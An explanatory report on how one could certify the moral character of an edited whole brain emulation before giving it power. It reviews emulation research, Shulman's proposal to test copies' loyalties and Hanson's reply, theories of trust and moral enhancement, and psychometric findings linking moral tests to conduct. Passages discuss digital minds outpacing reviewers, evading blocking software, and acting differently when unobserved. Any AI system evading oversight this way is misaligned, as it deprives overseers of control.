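# Measuring Moral Character Well Enough to Certify an Enhanced Mind

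## Why anyone would need to certify an edited emulation

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Technicians would scan a brain finely enough to recover its cells and the connections between them, write a model of how those cells act on one another, and run it. If the model is accurate enough, this emulation, or upload, would think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. Economists and philosophers have nonetheless argued since the 1990s about what a world with emulations would be like. Part of that argument is about trust, and in particular how anyone could know what an emulation would do with serious power before giving it that power.

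The question gets harder if somebody has edited the emulation. An edit here means a deliberate change to an emulation's software or parameters meant to alter its dispositions, for instance to make the person more honest or slower to take revenge. Anyone who vouches for the edited mind is certifying that it will meet a stated standard of conduct in a stated range of situations, and others rely on that certificate.

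### What changes when a person is software

Operators could copy an emulation as they copy any file. They could also save its state, let it run, and later restore the saved state. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson expects that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. An emulation's speed would depend on choice and budget. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through about 2.7 years in one of our days.

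Editing is the least understood of these powers. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by the science writer John Horgan, Hanson says that emulations would inherit their desires from evolution's "spaghetti code" and so want mostly what humans want. If so, most of what psychologists know about people should apply to an unedited emulation. How much would still apply after an edit is an open question that a certifier would have to address.

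### Where the technology stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it has none. The distinction matters for character because a mind that matches a trustworthy person only in familiar situations may behave differently from that person in unfamiliar ones.

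By this standard the field is at an early stage. Complete wiring maps (connectomes) exist only for small animals such as the nematode worm and the fruit fly. The largest volume of human brain mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers have fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 identified cells. Storing the images for a whole human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They also report that the field has no standard criteria for judging the quality of an emulation, and they exclude the preservation of personality from their scope.

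Newer projects do not change this much. Stanford University announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train it on scans of roughly 100 people over five years, so it will model human brains in general rather than copy any one person's.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, showed what happens without agreed criteria when it released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a model that used little more than the fly's wiring map and a very simple equation for each neuron. He acknowledged that the map did not include the fly's motor neurons, and that the fly could not form long-term memories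 because the model had no rule for changing connections. He also looked forward to human uploads that would be editable, faster than real time, and aligned with the person's own values.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, in the newsletter Preserving Hope, explains how the demonstration worked. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, switches on sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and then the program reads a few neurons that Eon's engineers had picked by hand and turns their activity into a command to go forward, turn left, groom or feed. Controllers in the body model, which other researchers had already trained to walk and groom, carry out the command. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and the demonstration included none of them. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar,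 otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system, 302 neurons in all, to a virtual fly body and trained the layers in between until the body walked. Public reviews of their preprint, *The digital sphinx*, were mixed. One reviewer called it a memorable proof that matching outputs does not mean matching internals. Another wanted the team to run a control they had proposed but not tried, with a randomly wired network in place of the worm model. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to say the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that as of September 2026 there was still no uploaded fly, even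 with a newer map that does include the nerve cord. A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delays, or the electrical properties of the cells.

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation concluded that validating any emulation means testing whether its inner workings correspond to the original's, and that success at a task is not enough to show this. Certifying the character of an edited emulation is harder still. Biologists can compare a model fly with a living one, but an edited person has no living original, because the edit was meant to produce someone who had not existed before.

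### Shulman's proposal and Hanson's reply

Testing emulations for their motives was proposed at least as early as Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The paper is mainly about "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will accept their own deletion to further the group's aims. Anyone building such a group has to know what its members want.

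His method relies on every copy of a saved emulation starting with the same motives and loyalties. Examiners put some copies through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations (tests built to look real, in which the subject can behave well or badly), and they also observe the emulation's software directly. Together, these should show clearly where its loyalties lie. Copies might still become different from one another as they have different experiences, so each one works only for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces it. If all this works, one examination covers any number of workers.

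The proposal is important because of its possible scale. Shulman imagines billions of copies of one saved state staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with perhaps one such copy for every other resident. A government of this kind could stop the development of weapons of mass destruction or enforce a liberal constitution. It could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He concludes that we might do best to shape the first emulations to be benevolent, through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

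He also expects editing. Developers could alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and he thinks most such experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few would make it more productive. If competition were intense, developers might adopt even edits that raised the risk of insanity or changed values. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered changing an emulation's motives directly, by giving it the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs and observing the effects.

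The weak point in Shulman's argument is the "clear picture" that the examination is supposed to give. He describes the examination in a single sentence and does not estimate how often an examiner would get it wrong. He also writes mostly about loyalty, which is narrower than good character, since a perfectly loyal copy serving a tyrant would pass.

*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, raises several objections that bear on certification. He doubts that a large mind's values sit in a separable part that one can read and copy like a small file. When parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may shift too, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of resources. Refreshing every worker from one saved state avoids this drift but discards what the workers have learned, and the single copy that is best on average may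 be much worse at each task than a specialist. Genetic and cultural evolution have also been fitting human minds for loyal teams for a very long time, so making them even more loyal would probably mean losses elsewhere, "such as in our mental agility".

This last argument is suggestive but not decisive. It works if evolution didn't make people more loyal because that would have weakened their other abilities. But the reason may instead be that a little disloyalty often benefits the individual, and then an editor with different aims might find ways to increase loyalty that do little harm to other abilities. Nobody can settle this without emulations to experiment on. A certifier therefore has to consider that an edit for trustworthiness could also damage judgment, which would make the mind a poor candidate for great power even if its intentions were good.

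Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the cooperation Shulman wants, without anyone inspecting values. This seems a strong point for emulations that work and trade, since we buy bread without asking the seller for a character certificate. It is weaker for emulations that enforce the contracts, because somebody has to hold the power that keeps everyone else to the rules.

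### Why ordinary trust is not enough

A bank hires a cashier after checking a reference or two and perhaps a criminal record. This is sensible because the bank is protected by more than the cashier's character. The till holds a limited sum, the other cashiers are different people, the auditor can correct most mistakes, and the references describe the same person who will do the job.

An edited emulation with great power lacks the protections that limit the harm a dishonest bank teller can do, because it may control far more than a till and its colleagues may be copies of itself. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in a hundred would steal if a certain opportunity came up. A bank that hires a thousand different people gets about ten thieves, along with 990 honest colleagues who may notice them. A bank that hires one person and makes a thousand copies has a 99% chance of no thieves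 and a 1% chance of a thousand, with no honest colleagues to report them. The expected number of thieves is ten in both cases, but the second bank's outcome depends entirely on its judgment of one person.

Some errors also cannot be undone. Operators can restore an emulation to an earlier saved state, which is an advantage over a human official, but doing so does not reverse what the emulation has done since. And if the police are themselves copies of the emulation, it is not obvious who would be able to restore them.

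Character references describe the person before the edit. The more thorough the edit, the less useful the references are as evidence about the emulation, and an edit slight enough to leave them accurate would hardly be worth making. The emulation could build up a new record, and quickly if it runs fast, but speed also makes it harder for examiners to keep up. If a mind runs at a thousand times human speed, a yearly review comes only once in every thousand years of its life.

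### Measuring a person

The certifier has to measure character. In this report, an instrument is any procedure that yields a score for character, such as a questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas, ratings by acquaintances or a staged temptation. Judging an instrument requires a few ideas from statistics.

**Correlation** describes how closely two measurements go together across a group of people. To calculate it for the heights and shoe sizes of a hundred adults, you express each figure as a distance above or below the group's average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation), then multiply each person's two figures and average the products. The result, r, lies between −1 and 1. At 1, you can predict shoe size exactly from height, while at 0, a straight-line prediction from height is no help. Values in between are easy to overrate. If both measurements follow the usual bell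 curve and r is 0.3, someone in the top half on one has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if the measurements were unrelated. The chance is 67% at 0.5 and only 86% even at 0.9 (arithmetic).

**Reliability** is how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. If you step on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 70, 74 and 67 kilograms, you can tell it is unreliable without a theory of weight. Researchers often report the reliability of a test as the correlation between people's scores in a first and a second round of testing.

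**Validity** is how well a score reflects or predicts what it is meant to. Shoe size can be measured very reliably, and among primary school children it correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among adults the correlation disappears. An instrument is therefore valid only for a particular purpose and population, and a high figure from one group may mean nothing in another. An edited emulation belongs to no tested group. Editing might also raise the score without improving the trait it is meant to measure, just as giving a child bigger shoes wouldn't improve their reading. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. The fly video had poor validity because a worm's nervous system could drive the same kind of performance.

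Poor reliability limits validity. Under the standard simple model, the observed correlation equals the underlying correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the underlying correlation between honesty as a test measures it and honesty as people practise it is 0.6. The test has a reliability of 0.8, but a single honest or dishonest act has a reliability of 0.2 because it depends heavily on mood and circumstance. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.24. If we instead use each person's average over many acts, with a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation doubles to 0.48, even though the people and the test are the same.

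Predicting an average is different from predicting one act. A colleague who is late one day in ten, at random, will be late about 25 times in 250 working days, and you would be surprised by fewer than 15 or more than 35. But you can say only that she will probably be on time next Tuesday, and that kind of prediction will be wrong one time in ten. The average is enough for drawing up the office rota, but if she is carrying the only key on the one morning that matters, you need to know whether she will be late that day.

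## Stating what the certificate claims

Before choosing a test, a certifier has to decide what the test should show. Suppose the candidate is an emulation of an electrical engineer who will run a country's electricity grid. She will be able to cut off whole regions when demand could bring the grid down, and her editors have tried to make her more honest and less vindictive. "She is more trustworthy now" can mean at least five things.

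The editors may mean that her moral judgment is better. Asked which region should lose power first, she gives a better answer with better reasons, and a panel can test this by marking her answers to hard cases. Or they may mean that her motives are better, so that she wants to keep people warm and no longer cares much about the mayor who once humiliated her. Good answers are weak evidence of better motives, because a vindictive engineer can give them too. A third possible claim is that she actually shares out the blackouts fairly and reports them honestly, even when this is against her interests. To check this claim about her conduct, the certifier has to watch what she does.

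A loyal controller does what the government that appointed her wants. She may behave like a well-motivated controller for years, until the government orders a blackout in a city that voted against it. Predictability is an even weaker claim than loyalty, because a controller who takes every bribe above a million dollars and refuses every smaller one is perfectly predictable.

### Trust, reliance and commitment

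In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trust requires more than predictability. We can rely on people's habits, fears and greed, but we trust them only when we depend on their good will towards us. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he did not keep his hours for their sake.

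The difference matters to a certifier. If the engineer reports honestly because she fears the auditors, her honesty will last only as long as they can hurt her, and great power tends to put people out of auditors' reach.

Baier also treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with C. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it, because nobody entrusted him with the decor. An engineer who uses blackouts to bring down a bad minister makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Yet a certifier can't remove all discretion from the job. Baier points out that even a child sent to post a letter may need some, because the mailbox may be sealed.

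Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, denies that trustworthiness depends on good will. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley (2019) defines it as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Her chapter *Trustworthiness* explains that people can therefore be trustworthy whatever their motives, provided they are careful about what they take on and diligent in doing it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, somebody reliably brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague might come to rely on the leftovers. The colleague has no grounds for complaint on a day when there are none, because the person with the lunch has made no commitment to share it.

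This makes competence part of trustworthiness. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, Hawley (2015) compares the scheming manipulator with two much nicer people: a woman who can't say no, takes on too much and misses her deadlines, and a man who overestimates his skill. Hawley suspects that many of us are untrustworthy in these ways far more often than we are deliberately dishonest. An edit for kindness would not make either of these two people more trustworthy, and it might make the woman less so.

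Hawley also describes an opposite vice, the over-caution of people who avoid breaking promises by never making any. An engineer who refuses ever to cut power to a region breaks no promise to that region, but the whole grid may fail as a result. She committed to making such decisions when she took the job, so a certifier should count a failure to act as a breach of that commitment too.

Hawley's account seems better for writing the standard, because anyone can check whether the engineer has kept a commitment, and a broken commitment harms the public whatever the motive. Baier's is more useful for judging the evidence, because no examiner can test every situation, and the engineer's reasons for behaving well in the tested situations are a large part of our evidence about how they would behave in the others.

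Psychologists have a broader notion than either. *Moral character* (Cohen and Morse, 2014) defines the term as a person's disposition to think, feel and behave ethically or unethically, and divides it into three elements. Consideration of others is a motive. Self-regulation is an ability, chiefly to resist what is pleasant now and harmful later. Moral identity is valuing morality and wanting to see oneself as a moral person. An edit could easily raise one of these without changing the others, producing, say, a mind that cares a great deal about strangers but can't control its temper. Cohen and Morse developed their model for people at work. If the elements tend to go together in such people, a good score on one is some evidence of the others. Editing may have removed that correlation in an emulation, so a certifier would have to measure each element separately.

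Cohen and Morse add that character affects which situations people enter and create. An honest treasurer may stay honest partly by insisting on a second signature. An examiner who chooses all the situations never sees that side of character, which matters more in a mind powerful enough to arrange its own.

### What counts as a moral improvement

Bioethicists have had a version of this argument since 2008, about drugs and genetic changes that might make people morally better. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, found more than 100 academic articles on it in ten years. The definitions in that literature apply well to emulations because they concern what it would be to improve someone, by whatever means, though the empirical findings may not, since editing software differs from giving someone a drug.

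On the definition in *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008), people morally enhance themselves if they change themselves in a way that they can reasonably expect to give them better future motives, "taken in sum", than they would otherwise have had. Douglas says that such a person need not have a better character or act better. His examples of such changes are a weaker aversion to some racial group and a weaker impulse to violence.

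A certifier who followed Douglas would have to look at the whole set of motives, since an edit that removes one bad motive may strengthen another. The certifier would also have to consider the job, because Douglas observes that love may be the best motive for a parent and legal reasoning for a judge. He adds that more sympathy would not improve someone already overwhelmed by it. An engineer with too much sympathy might be unable to cut anyone off. His definition also depends on what people could reasonably expect, so an edit can count as a moral enhancement and still fail. Editors who say "We enhanced her" are therefore reporting what they had reason to expect, but the certifier needs to know the actual result.

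In *GETTING MORAL ENHANCEMENT RIGHT*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2011) are more specific about which dispositions matter, naming altruism and a sense of justice. They think humans evolved both but apply them mainly within their own group, so a certifier would want to see how the engineer treats people she has no ties to. They also insist that knowing what is good is not enough, because the motive to do it has to be strong enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism and fear of outsiders. On this view, the panel would learn little from marking her answers to hard cases, and the certifier should test her motives against a real temptation.

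John Harris, their most persistent critic, puts reasoning first. In *Moral enhancement and freedom*, he argues that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement are old ones such as education and socialization. In a passage in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, he argues that people who claim to act morally must be ready to defend what they do with reasons, and that "I just felt like it" will never be enough. He adds that we may sometimes have to hurt people deliberately even when we don't want to, for instance to defend others. This is a strong point in the case of the grid, where protecting most people means leaving some without power. Harris would have the certifier ask for reasons and check whether they hold up in unfamiliar cases.

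His other objection, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God has made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argues that autonomy requires the freedom to choose to fall. Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If we can be free even when causes fully determine our choices, then enhancement takes no freedom away, and an enhanced person finds an atrocity impossible only in the sense that any decent person does. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, then no enhancement can be completely effective. A certifier need not choose between these, but in the second case nobody could honestly promise a breach rate of zero.

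The dispute is sharpest over what Persson and Savulescu call the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they defend it as a justified way to protect victims, but in *Enharrisment* they deny that it would be a moral enhancement. Pugh (2017) reaches the same conclusion from Douglas's definition in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, because people whose freedom to act is restricted may keep all their bad motives. If the engineer's editors had installed a similar device, her conduct might be excellent, but a certificate would then certify the blocking software, and it would lapse as soon as anyone, including the engineer, found a way around it.

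### When moral theories disagree

The certifier can't wait for philosophers to agree on which motives are good. Douglas looks for overlap between moral theories by picking emotions that interfere with both sympathy and reasoning, so that weakening them would sometimes be an improvement under any plausible theory. This overlap is limited. Most theories condemn blacking out a town from spite, but they may differ on whether a hospital in a small town should keep its power at the expense of a large city.

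For cases like the hospital, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, suggest improving the processes by which people reach moral judgments, drawing on early work by the philosopher John Rawls. A certifier could then check how the engineer reasons without first deciding which answer is right. This helps assess the engineer's judgment but doesn't show whether the engineer will act on it, since someone who reasons impeccably can still take the bribe.

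Fabiano also warns about traits that everybody seems to favour. A drug that made individuals more cooperative could increase conflict between groups, because people may become more devoted to their own side. He wants any scheme of moral enhancement to be robust to moral uncertainty, and thinks the most promising guide is some form of virtue theory, which looks at the balance between traits.

For a particular job, it is probably easiest to certify compliance with published rules. Legislators, or whoever has the authority, can decide how to rank hospitals and cities. The engineer then has to follow the ranking and report truthfully, which people with very different moral theories can agree to want. The rules will not cover unforeseen cases, and for those the certifier will have to fall back on the engineer's judgment and motives.

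### Why a fidelity test is not enough

Tests that compare an emulation with its original measure fidelity, which Linssen and Koene (2025) define in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* as the degree to which the two correspond. They propose a large battery of tests, covering everything from the firing patterns of neurons to mazes, memory tasks, language and social behaviour. They stress that a score measures correspondence and is not something to improve, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. They also regard passing as necessary but not sufficient.

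A moral edit is meant to make the mind differ from the original. Suppose the engineer scored 60 on some measure of honesty before the edit. Scores of 75 and 45 afterwards would count as equally bad on a fidelity test, because both are 15 points from the original. A score of 60 would be perfect fidelity, but it would suggest that the edit had done nothing. Fidelity also doesn't show that the original was good enough, since a faithful emulation of a thief would also steal.

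Examiners can still use the tests before the edit to check that the emulation is close enough to the engineer for her record to be evidence about it. Linssen and Koene expect that uploading may itself change someone's personality and goals, and suggest testing right after the upload, before such changes accumulate. After the edit, examiners can retest abilities that should not have changed, such as memory, planning and knowledge of electrical engineering. A drop in those scores would be a sign of damage, which Hanson worried could result from editing minds for loyalty.

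### Better than before, or good enough

Douglas's definition is comparative. It requires better motives than the person would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe what a human patient's motives would otherwise have been, but examiners can start the edited and unedited versions of an emulation from the same saved state and give them the same tests. If a test overstates both scores by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the error. This is a much better experiment than psychologists can run on people, and it makes the comparative claim the easier one to support.

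The people who depend on the grid need an absolute claim, that the engineer is safe enough to hold this much power. Suppose she would have abused her position on one opportunity in a hundred before the edit, and would do so on one in a thousand after it. She is then ten times less likely to abuse any given opportunity, but if she gets 500 independent opportunities in a year, the chance of at least one abuse is still 39% (1 − 0.999^500).

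Persson and Savulescu argue that harming is easier than benefiting, which is a reason to take the absolute claim seriously. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. They compare a complex thing such as a life to a house of cards, which needs all or most of its cards in place and falls if you remove one. Their argument is about whole populations with access to terrible weapons, but it applies at least as well to one mind that controls a country's power supply, whose thousands of good decisions may not make up for one catastrophic one.

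An edit can also leave a person safe enough without making her safer than she was before. For example, it might make an exceptionally honest person slightly less honest. If somebody has to run the grid anyway, it is also reasonable to ask whether she is safer than the human who runs it now. Since "safer" could refer to either comparison, a certifier who uses the word should name the person she is being compared with.

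### A worked certificate

The following certificate for the engineer is invented, including its numbers.

| Part | What the certifier claims |
|---|---|
| Standard | She will cut off customers when, and only when, the grid would otherwise fail, and will choose them by the published ranking. She will report every cut truthfully, give prompt warning if she can't do part of the job, and not try to widen her own powers. |
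| Range of situations | Equipment faults, storms, cyberattacks, bribes, threats, unlawful orders from the government, and periods when nobody is checking. One copy runs at a time, with no further edits. War is excluded, and so is any other job. |
| Tolerated breach rate | In each kind of situation, at most one deliberate breach per 100,000 opportunities and one honest mistake per 1,000. |
| Duration | One calendar year or one year of her own experience, whichever ends first. |

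An opportunity is an occasion when she could break the standard. If she has 200 in the year, the chance that she deliberately breaks it even once is at most about 0.2%. The certifier needs a separate number for how sure it must be that the true rate is this low, which depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Deliberate breaches and honest mistakes have separate limits because they require different evidence, and because a person who means harm can choose the worst moment for it.

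The words "in each kind of situation" matter because an average over all situations can hide a serious failing. Suppose that one opportunity for misconduct in 100,000 is an unlawful order to black out a city. A controller who obeyed every such order but never otherwise misbehaved would have an overall rate of one in 100,000, and would pass if the certifier used that rate. Even a separate rate for each kind of situation assumes that her response to one bribe helps predict her response to the next, which situationists would question.

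The certificate's duration is measured in both calendar time and her experienced time because operators can choose how fast she runs. At a thousand times human speed, a certificate valid for one year of her experience would expire in just under nine hours.

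## How well tests of moral judgment predict conduct

The engineer's certificate is a claim about what she will do. The easiest evidence to gather would be her answers on a test of moral judgment. Psychologists have been testing moral judgment for more than half a century, and their most popular test now takes a human up to 45 minutes. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would finish it in under three seconds, so examiners could quickly compare the edited and unedited versions. The value of that comparison would depend on how closely scores track conduct. Among humans the two are correlated, but much too weakly to support a certificate like hers.

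### Kohlberg's interview and the Defining Issues Test

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg started this line of research in the 1950s by interviewing people about invented dilemmas. In the best-known one, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the interviewer asks whether he should steal it, and why. Only the reasons are scored. "No, because he'd go to prison" and "Yes, because he'd have nobody to cook for him" would both score near the bottom of Kohlberg's six stages, because both are about what happens to Heinz. In the middle stages, people appeal to what a good husband would do or to the need for laws. In the top stages, which few people reach, they appeal to principles by which they judge the laws.

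Interviews are slow to score, so in the 1970s James Rest turned the idea into a multiple-choice test, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes a revised version with five stories. In one, Mustaq Singh's family is starving while a rich man in the village hoards food and waits for the price to rise. People say whether Singh should steal some of the food, then rate how much each of twelve questions matters to the decision and rank the top four. Some questions concern personal interests, such as whether Singh is brave enough to risk arrest. Others concern maintaining norms ("Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?"). The postconventional questions, which correspond to Kohlberg's highest stages, include whether the law is blocking a basic claim that every member of society has.

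Han, Dawson and colleagues explain how to calculate the test's original score, the P score, in *Developmental Level of Moral Judgment Influences Behavioral Patterns during Moral Decision-making*. A postconventional question earns 4 points if the person ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth, so each story has 10 points available. If the engineer ranks the question about basic claims first, the community's laws second, another postconventional question third and Singh's courage fourth, she gets 4 + 2 = 6 points. If she gets 20 of the 50 points available over five stories, her P score is 40, whether or not she thinks Singh should take the food.

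The newer N2 score also reflects how much lower a test-taker rates the personal-interest questions than the postconventional ones. Two people with the same P score can therefore get different N2 scores if one of them rates a personal-interest question, such as the one about Singh's courage, nearly as high as a postconventional one about people's basic claims.

Each story also includes impressive-sounding but meaningless material. In Singh's story, it is a question about reconciling "the epitome of eating" with "the culpability of stealing". People who rank such questions highly are probably choosing them for how they sound, and researchers discard answer sheets that show this or other signs of carelessness. This can exclude many participants. Han and colleagues had to drop 87 of 246 students from one analysis.

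Another reason Rest preferred multiple choice was that he did not trust people's explanations of their own thinking. He and his colleagues observe that Kohlberg's subjects talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while the psychologist Carol Gilligan's subjects talked like feminists. Rest and his colleagues suspect that people asked to explain a moral judgment often repeat the psychologist's own theory.

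DIT scores rise steeply with schooling. In the 1999 study, the average N2 score was 20.5 among American ninth-graders (aged about 14 or 15), 30.6 among new college students, 40.4 among final-year students, and 53.3 among graduate and professional students, most of whom were training to be dentists. In mixed samples, education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores. The test is fairly reliable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between scores when people take it twice. So it measures something people learn, but learning it need not make them more honest, and an emulation that acquired a dentist's education might score ten points higher and still take bribes.

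Scores also correlate with political attitudes, typically at 0.40 to 0.60. Nicholas Emler and two colleagues argued in 1983 that differences between adults' scores are really differences in political ideology. Rest and colleagues reply that N2 still correlates at 0.51 with views on civil liberties after controlling for political identity and religious belief. This seems a good answer to Emler, but it compares one set of opinions with another. On conduct, they cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour correlated significantly with DIT scores. (The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* gives the count as 37 in an otherwise similar account.) Neither count is much use to a certifier, because even a tiny correlation is statistically significant in a large enough sample.

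### Asking people about themselves

Moral identity scales measure, without using dilemmas, how much being a moral person matters to someone. This is one of the three elements of character in Cohen and Morse's model. In the most popular scale, by Karl Aquino and Americus Reed, people read nine adjectives, including "caring", "fair", "hardworking" and "honest", and picture somebody who has all these qualities. They then rate ten statements. Half are about wanting to be such a person ("I strongly desire to have these characteristics"), and half are about showing it to others through things like clothes, hobbies and reading. Each half gets its own score. Researchers who want to predict conduct usually prefer the first half, which has predicted it better.

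Honesty-Humility is one of six broad traits in the HEXACO personality inventory, which the psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton developed. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they would never accept a bribe, however large. Some statements describe the opposite of honesty, such as being tempted to use counterfeit money if there were no risk. Scorers reverse the ratings for those statements, so that strong agreement counts as 1 instead of 5, and then average all the ratings.

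This sounds closer to the engineer's certificate than Mustaq Singh does, since bribes are on her list of situations. But she is only predicting her own behaviour. Even if she answers sincerely, she may never have received a large offer, and the edit may have left her with an outdated picture of herself. (Whether people answer sincerely when a job depends on it is a separate problem.)

### How closely scores and conduct go together

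Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) was an early attempt to collect the evidence. Of 15 studies that compared young delinquents with other young people, 10 found that the delinquents reasoned at a lower stage. The results seemed to depend on how the studies tested reasoning. Nine of eleven studies that asked people to produce their own reasons found a difference, but none of the three that asked them to choose among ready-made reasons did.

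Blasi counted results, but later reviewers used meta-analysis, which averages the sizes of the correlations. Wu and Liu (2014) did this for moral reasoning in *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior*, and Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) did it for moral identity in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior*. Malti and Krettenauer (2013), in *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior*, reviewed the emotions that children and adolescents expect to feel after doing right or wrong.

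| What the test measures | Conduct | Studies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning (Wu and Liu) | Ethical | 50 in all, with 16,738 people | 0.24 |
| Moral reasoning (Wu and Liu) | Unethical | The same 50 | −0.19 |
| Moral identity (Hertz and Krettenauer) | Helping others, avoiding harm, professional ethics | 111 | 0.22 |
| Expected emotions (Malti and Krettenauer) | Helpful and antisocial | 42, with 8,009 people | 0.18 |

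*Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders* (Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela, 2018) cites a correlation of 0.20 between moral reasoning and a wide variety of behaviour, from Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015). The choice of instrument matters surprisingly little. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity does no better than the alternatives, although many researchers had expected it to do much better than moral reasoning, on the theory that people act on what they care about. Their correlation of 0.22 is about average for effects in social psychology.

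These averages hide differences between groups. Wu and Liu found that reasoning is more weakly related to immoral behaviour in adults than in children and adolescents, which makes it less useful to a certifier concerned mainly with adult misconduct. In Hertz and Krettenauer's data, the correlation was 0.23 in individualistic countries and 0.14 in collectivist ones, though only ten studies came from the latter.

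A correlation can also be too high because both measures are self-reports. Someone who wants to look good may exaggerate both how much honesty matters to him and how honest he has been, and the two answers will agree even if neither is true. Over half of the results that Hertz and Krettenauer collected came entirely from self-reports, and these gave a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was 0.17 when researchers watched what people did.

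Vanity is probably only part of the reason for the difference. Reports by other people, who have less reason to flatter, also gave a correlation of 0.25. Both kinds of report usually cover many occasions, whereas a laboratory researcher may see only one act. So Hertz and Krettenauer seem right to call the inflation modest. Methods that avoid self-description, such as timing how fast people pair "me" with "honest", predicted conduct less well, with a correlation of 0.12, although only ten studies had used them.

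The best results for a questionnaire come from using Honesty-Humility scores to predict cheating. In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private and win money if they report a particular number. Researchers can't tell which individuals lied, but they can estimate how many did from the odds of winning. If 600 people play, about 100 should win honestly. If 250 claim the prize, about 150 of the 500 losers have lied, or 30%. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who Lies?*, reanalysed 16 such studies with 5,002 people, using a statistical model that allows for the honest winners. Each one-unit increase in Honesty-Humility multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.53, so if half of one group would cheat, about 35% would cheat in a group scoring one unit higher.

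Participants told actual lies for money, so self-reported conduct can't have inflated the result. But the prizes were small, no victim was present, and the expected penalty for getting caught was zero. The engineer might be honest about a few dollars and still give in to a threat against her family. A group in which 35% cheat is better than one in which 50% do, but neither should be left in charge of the electricity.

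### Delinquents and psychopaths

Studies of young offenders give larger figures. Férriz Romeral and colleagues combined 72 such studies, covering 9,819 young people, and found a correlation of −0.34 between moral reasoning and officially recorded delinquency, after correcting for the unreliability of the measures. They compare this with a meta-analysis of 50 studies by Stams and colleagues (2006), in which delinquents scored on average 0.76 standard deviations below other adolescents. If scores follow a bell curve, the average delinquent scored below about 78% of the others.

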